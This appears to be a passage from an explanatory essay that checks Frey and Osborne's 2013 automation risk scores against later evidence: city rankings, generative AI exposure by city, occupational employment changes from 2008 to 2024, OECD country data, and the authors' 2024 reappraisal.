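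Frey and colleagues trace this divergence to the personal computer. In the 1970s new jobs were mostly routine, which put highly educated cities at a disadvantage, but from the 1980s new jobs increasingly needed the skills those cities had. *Technology Shocks and Urban Development* provides the evidence by comparing the share of workers in new jobs across 363 US cities, decade by decade.

For the 2000s, Berger and Frey put the share of workers in new industries at 1.8% in San Jose and 0.2% in Grand Rapids, Michigan. To test whether education was the cause, they used each city's distance from the colleges that states founded with federal land grants under an 1862 law. This distance still predicts how many graduates a city has, but is unlikely to affect its internet industry in any other way. On this test, a city with 10 percentage points more graduates had about 0.13 points more of its workers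 in new industries. The simple correlation gives 0.19 points, so education seems to explain much of the pattern but not all.

However, Berger and Frey applied the same national share of new titles to every city, so San Jose scores highly because many people there work in computing, whether or not their own employers do anything new. When Berger and Frey controlled for the size of each city's computer industry, the link with education weakened by about a third.

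Other studies support the general finding. *Measuring and Predicting “New Work” in the United States* (Kim, Merritt and Peri, 2024) found that a place's supply of college graduates in 1980 was the strongest predictor of new work. *Where Have All the Good Jobs Gone?* (Hanson and Moretti, 2025) reports that the regions with good jobs now depend more on skilled services they sell elsewhere and have had faster growth in low-wage local services.

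But jobs linked to a given technology may not stay concentrated. *The Geography of New Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) followed 20 technologies through patents, newspapers and company earnings calls. Jobs linked to a technology began in a few local hubs and spread across the country, and their pay and educational requirements fell as they spread. Berger and Frey studied industries less than ten years old, so their results would mainly reflect the early stage.

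### Which cities were most at risk

The 2016 report adds Berger, Frey and Osborne's ranking of major US cities. They applied the 2013 occupation scores to the jobs in each city and calculated the share at high risk of automation. A "city" here is a commuting area, which can include several towns.

| City | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|
| Boston | 38.4% |
| Washington, D.C. | 38.4% |
| San Francisco | 41.7% |
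| Los Angeles | 47.0% |
| Las Vegas | 49.1% |
| Fresno | 53.8% |

Some cities in the report's "most at risk" column have a smaller share of jobs at risk than the national figure of 47%. The share is about 46% in Houston, Sacramento and Dayton, and Los Angeles matches the national figure. This is probably because the ranking leaves out small towns and rural areas, which would have higher shares.

Frey and colleagues attribute the differences between cities mainly to industry. Cities that depended on a few industries had more jobs at high risk than cities with a mix of industries, and manufacturing cities had more than those specialising in finance, education or professional services. Cities that relied on service jobs were also exposed, which Frey and colleagues considered new. Las Vegas fits this description, since hotel and restaurant jobs have high risk scores. They describe Grand Rapids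 as the only Rust Belt manufacturing city on the list, although Dayton and Reading, Pennsylvania, seem to qualify too.

The safer cities also had higher wages, more patents and more workers in new industries, so the report predicted that automation would widen the gap between rich and poor cities. It advised cities to attract skilled workers and become more innovative. But the link between skills and lower risk is partly built into the scores, because jobs that need originality and persuasion get low scores and graduates hold most of those jobs. If a lawyer moved from Boston to Fresno, Fresno's percentage of jobs at risk would fall without anyone's job becoming safer.

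### Generative AI and the order of cities

A decade later, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* came to nearly the opposite conclusion about which cities would be most affected. Brookings combined local employment data with OpenAI's ratings of each occupation's exposure, meaning how far generative AI could do or assist with its tasks. It estimated that 43% of workers in San Jose could see at least half of their tasks affected, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. San Francisco, New York and Washington were also among the most exposed cities, and Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, were among the least. Route Fifty's *‘Not your parents’ automation’* (2025) adds Seattle, Boulder and Salt Lake City to the highly exposed cities.

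San Francisco, New York and Washington moved from the safe end of the 2016 ranking to the exposed end of the new one, and Las Vegas moved the other way. These four moves do not prove that the whole order is reversed, and the differences between more typical places are small. Average exposure is 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones.

Later county data show the same concentration. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found in *The political geography of AI exposure* that 62 of the 100 most exposed US counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. They attribute this to the kinds of jobs people do there.

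The percentages are not comparable, because Frey and Osborne's scores describe whether a machine could do a whole job, while exposure includes cases where AI makes a worker more productive and no job is lost. The drop in Las Vegas's figure from 49.1% to 31% therefore does not mean that jobs there became safer. Brookings' figures may also be averages labelled as shares, as the World Bank's seem to be, since Brookings describes multiplying average exposure ratings by employment.

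The two rankings differ mainly because views of what computers can do have changed. Frey and Osborne's group labelled lawyers as not automatable in 2013, while Brookings lists them among the workers whose tasks suit generative AI best. Cities with many lawyers, analysts and programmers therefore look safe on the older scores and exposed on the newer ones, even if their mix of jobs has stayed the same.

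## What happened to the jobs and countries marked at risk

Employment figures test Frey and Osborne's scores only indirectly. Employers may keep hiring for an automatable job, for example because cheaper production raises demand, and employment can fall for reasons unrelated to machines. The period of "a decade or two" from 2013 could also last until 2033, so it may not be over.

High-scoring occupations did grow more slowly than low-scoring ones, as would be expected if the scores measured something real and employers acted on it. But the difference was modest, and the exceptions were large.

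### Employment in high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland compared the risk scores with US employment growth in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations (those scored above 0.7) and by 10.9% in the rest, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The link was clearer when they used the scores themselves instead of the cut-off. Employment in an occupation scored 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than in one scored 0. But the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth. The number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

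The think tank ITIF extended the comparison to the end of 2021 in *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022). It found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation in losses. Insurance underwriters, which ITIF lists as the riskiest occupation, grew by 16.4%, while recreational therapists, listed as the safest, declined by 8.9%. The title wrongly presents the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but the weak correlation is still a problem for anyone who used the scores to predict which jobs would shrink.

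It is also unclear how much the scores added to what economists already knew. Since the early 2000s, they had sorted jobs by whether they were routine and whether they were manual or cognitive. Coelli and Borland found that routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical work, grew by about 1% between 2013 and 2018, while the other groups grew by 11% to 12%. After accounting for these groups, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the scores from zero. Frey and Osborne had said that the older categories were inadequate because computers were moving beyond routine work, but up to 2018 those categories predicted employment better than the scores did.

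Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, also found that automation harmed routine work most. After the 2008 financial crisis, it reduced low-wage employment in both manual and cognitive routine jobs. It was also associated with more demand for jobs that involve dealing with people, which fits Frey and Osborne's view of social intelligence as a bottleneck to automation.

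In the most recent test, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched 70 occupations to the 2013 scores and calculated how US employment in each changed from 2019 to 2024. On average, high-risk occupations shrank by 3%, medium-risk ones shrank by 6% and low-risk ones grew by 8%.

These are simple averages, so dredge operators count as much as forklift drivers, and a few small occupations have a large effect. Without models, whose employment rose by 131%, the high-risk average is about −6%, the same as for medium-risk jobs. Leaving out prosthodontists, dentists who specialise in replacing teeth, lowers the low-risk average from 8% to about 5%. The gap between low-risk jobs and the rest remains after both changes.

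The 70 occupations are not a representative sample, however. They come from the top and bottom of a ranking of how well Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot can help with each job, so most occupations are missing. The period also includes the pandemic. Ding and Saenz Molina (2020), in *“Forced Automation” by COVID-19?*, found that the pandemic displaced more workers in automatable occupations than in others. Pandemic closures, rather than automation, may therefore have started some of the decline in high-risk jobs.

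### Cashiers, drivers and telemarketers

In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel followed 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples of threatened jobs. These occupations made up about a fifth of US employment. Employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all jobs.

This is a better test of the writings than of the scores, because the list includes surgeons and lawyers, whom Frey and Osborne's group had labelled not automatable. The list also combines two sets of jobs that grew at very different rates. Ten occupations that older computers had probably not affected much, including truck drivers and cleaners, grew by 13.9%. The other 17, including cashiers, programmers and ticket agents, grew by only 2.7%.

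Cashiers, with a score of 0.97, numbered 3.55 million in 2008 and 3.60 million in 2019. The Bureau projected that their number would fall to 3.34 million by 2029, mainly because of self-checkout and mobile payments, which need little AI. Heavy-truck drivers were a common example because of self-driving vehicles, but their number rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 2.03 million in 2019.

Broady and colleagues cover some occupations up to 2024. The two periods in the table are not strictly comparable, because only the earlier figures include the self-employed.

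| Occupation | 2013 score | Change in jobs, 2008–18 | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% | −51% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | −3% | −3% |
| Forklift and industrial truck drivers | 0.93 | +1% | +28% |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49% | −9% |
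| Journalists | 0.07 | −28% | −6% |

Something other than automation of the work itself seems to have mattered most for both telemarketers and journalists. The Bureau attributed most of the earlier decline in telemarketing to "do not call" registries and caller ID, although telemarketing looks like the clearest success for the scores. Journalists had one of the lowest scores in the table but lost more than a quarter of their jobs in the first period, as readers and advertisers moved online.

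The numbers of customer service representatives and interpreters both grew quickly until 2018 and then fell. Both jobs mainly involve language, and both rank high for Copilot use. The Bureau had expected the number of interpreters to grow by 20% between 2019 and 2029. Generative AI is a plausible cause of the reversal, but the figures don't distinguish its effect from those of the pandemic and offshoring. The Bureau also underestimated growth in the number of forklift drivers, projecting only 3% over the whole decade.

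### Did high-scoring jobs become more automated?

Another approach is to measure automation itself. In O*NET surveys, workers rate how automated their job is from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). *Predicting Job Automation* (Sampson, 2024) compared the ratings in the 2011 and 2023 editions of the O*NET database for 397 jobs that had been surveyed again in between.

Frey and Osborne's scores explained about 10% of the variation in how automated each job was in 2023. The 2011 answers explained 46%, so assuming no change would have predicted the 2023 levels much better than the scores did. On their own, the scores explained none of the change between the 2011 and 2023 editions.

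One result supports the scores. Among jobs equally automated in 2011, those with higher scores were more automated in 2023. The effect was small, with a job scored 1 ending up about 0.19 points above a job scored 0 on the five-point scale.

Average reported automation in the survey fell slightly, even though technology clearly advanced over the period. Sampson suggests that people stop regarding familiar software as automation, and that fully automated jobs drop out of the survey because no workers are left to answer it. Sampson also found that the jobs that were least automated in 2011 had the largest increases, and wonders whether AI was reaching skilled professions. Chance could produce the same pattern. Most jobs had only about 30 respondents, so some had unusually low averages in 2011 and would have moved back towards the middle anyway.

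Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 reports of this kind on 832 US jobs from 1999 to 2019. They found that two published measures of vulnerability to automation added little to 25 ordinary job features, such as whether equipment speed sets the pace of work. Increases in reported automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.

They go too far in concluding that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes. By their own account, the best predictors reflect traditional kinds of automation, so the results are little guide to a technology that works differently. Hanson also concedes in *Automation*, his summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, that reporting standards may have drifted, in which case automation could have risen a lot without showing up in the data.

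### Countries

The main international test is the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), a policy brief on research by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez. They studied 38 broad occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using Nedelkoska and Quintini's task-based estimates of risk rather than Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores.

Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18% in the safer half. The gap was larger than in the American studies, perhaps partly because broad groups smooth out the odd results of small occupations. Employment fell most, by 13.5%, among clerical support workers outside the main clerical groups. Food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, had the second-fastest growth.

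Job tenure also fell more in riskier occupations, especially among older workers. The difference was slight, at about one month over seven years for every 10 percentage points of risk. Workers with little education were concentrated in risky jobs, but their employment rate kept pace with that of other groups, largely because there were fewer of them each year.

There was no such link between countries. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia, but employment did not grow more slowly in countries where the share was higher, or in those that installed more robots. The OECD suggests that automation raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand. It found some evidence for this, since productivity grew faster in countries with more jobs at risk. But poorer countries often have faster productivity growth as they catch up with richer ones, and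 21 countries are too few to separate the two explanations.

None of these tests covers China, India or Ethiopia. A test based on existing jobs would not be very informative for Ethiopia, because most jobs there are on farms, and people leave farms as a country develops, whether or not new machines replace them. The finding about robots also does not settle whether Frey's warning about factory jobs in poorer countries was right, because it comes mostly from rich countries that installed the robots.

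### How the bottlenecks held up

Frey and Osborne returned to their predictions after the release of ChatGPT, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). They recalled that in 2013 they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects as being at low risk of automation. They now thought that AI had weakened all three bottlenecks but removed none of them.

Frey and Osborne changed their minds most about social intelligence. They argued that AI can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. They expected firms to automate brief, transactional exchanges and keep people for long relationships that depend on trust. Amazon, for example, used AI to negotiate small contracts but kept human account managers for major brands such as Nestlé. This distinction between remote and face-to-face work is more useful than the original social intelligence bottleneck, which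 treated a call-centre worker's conversations and a nurse's as the same kind of skill.

On creativity, Frey and Osborne thought that AI could recombine existing ideas but not make conceptual leaps, so it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. Their reason, much the same as in 2013, was that nobody can specify the goal for something completely new.

That view now looks wrong in at least one field. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Mathematics suits AI because others can check whether a proof is correct, so Frey and Osborne's argument may still apply to art or fashion, where success is a matter of taste. But it no longer justifies a low risk score for every job that needs originality, which was the best single predictor of their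 labels.

Programming has changed too. In 2024 Frey and Osborne wrote that GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, "won't replace coders". Broady and colleagues cite Spotify's statement in early 2026 that its best developers had stopped writing code themselves, and Anthropic's estimate from usage data that AI could automate nearly 75% of programming tasks.

They were most confident about physical work, where they expected robots and driverless vehicles to stay mainly in structured places such as warehouses and mines, because mistakes in traffic can kill people and engineers cannot prepare a system for every rare event. Broady and colleagues are more impressed by recent robots, including a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid, Atlas, that uses a single AI model to walk, grasp objects and recover when it drops one. These demonstrations show that the physical bottleneck is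 weakening, but not that robots can do a cleaner's or plumber's job reliably at a price employers would pay.

Broady and colleagues' evidence on social intelligence has a similar limitation. They cite a 2025 study in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Choosing a good response on a test is easier than calming an angry customer, though the difference may not be large for remote work.

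Frey and Osborne also used the reappraisal to criticise estimates based on the share of a job's tasks that machines can do. Electric street lights made most of the lamplighter's tasks unnecessary without any robot that could climb ladders and light gas lamps, so a count of automatable tasks would have wrongly rated the job as safe. This is a good reason to distrust low task-based estimates such as 9%. It also counts against the 2013 labels, which started from descriptions of existing tasks, although the group that assigned them could allow for some simplification.

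Their specific predictions had mixed results. They named telemarketers, forklift drivers and copy editors as jobs likely to disappear. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by 51% among telemarketers and by 33% among proofreaders and copy markers, but rose by 28% among forklift drivers. They also cited fashion models as an early success for their predictions, because companies had begun to generate digital ones. Yet in Broady and colleagues' data, both employment and average pay for models more than doubled, though these figures may be unreliable because the occupation is small.

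Frey and Osborne doubted that larger models alone would widen the scope of automation much, because training data were running out and costs were high. They expected the bottlenecks to hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs". That condition makes the prediction hard to test, since any surprising advance could count as a breakthrough.

### Generative AI and employment up to 2024

The Copilot ranking orders jobs very differently from the 2013 scores. It is based on 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Copilot in 2024, and ranks occupations by how much of their work the assistant could successfully help with. In Broady and colleagues' tables, 12 of the 36 occupations from the top of the ranking had been low risk in 2013, and 21 of the 34 from the bottom had been high risk. Most of those 21 are manual jobs, such as roofing and paving.

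Total employment in the jobs that suit Copilot best rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, to 8.6 million, while employment in the jobs that suit it least fell by about 1%. These totals give large occupations more weight, unlike the averages by risk level. Employment in the best-suited group fell slightly in 2024 after three years of growth, but a single small decline is too little evidence of a trend.

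Frey and Osborne had expected generative AI to affect pay before it affected the number of jobs. They compared it to Uber, which let drivers without much local knowledge compete with experienced ones. A study Frey co-wrote found that Uber reduced drivers' hourly earnings by about 10%. Average pay rose by 22% in the jobs that suit Copilot best and by 25% in those that suit it least. This difference fits their prediction but is too small to attribute to AI, especially since employers were short of manual workers after the pandemic.

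Data that end in 2024 also leave out the changes Spotify described and most of the recent advances in AI. For 2026, Broady and colleagues have only layoff announcements. US employers announced 83,387 job cuts in April, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm suggested that technology companies were moving money from jobs to AI, even where AI was not doing the work of the people who left. Such losses depend on a company's budget rather than on whether a machine can do the job, so the 2013 scores could not have predicted them.
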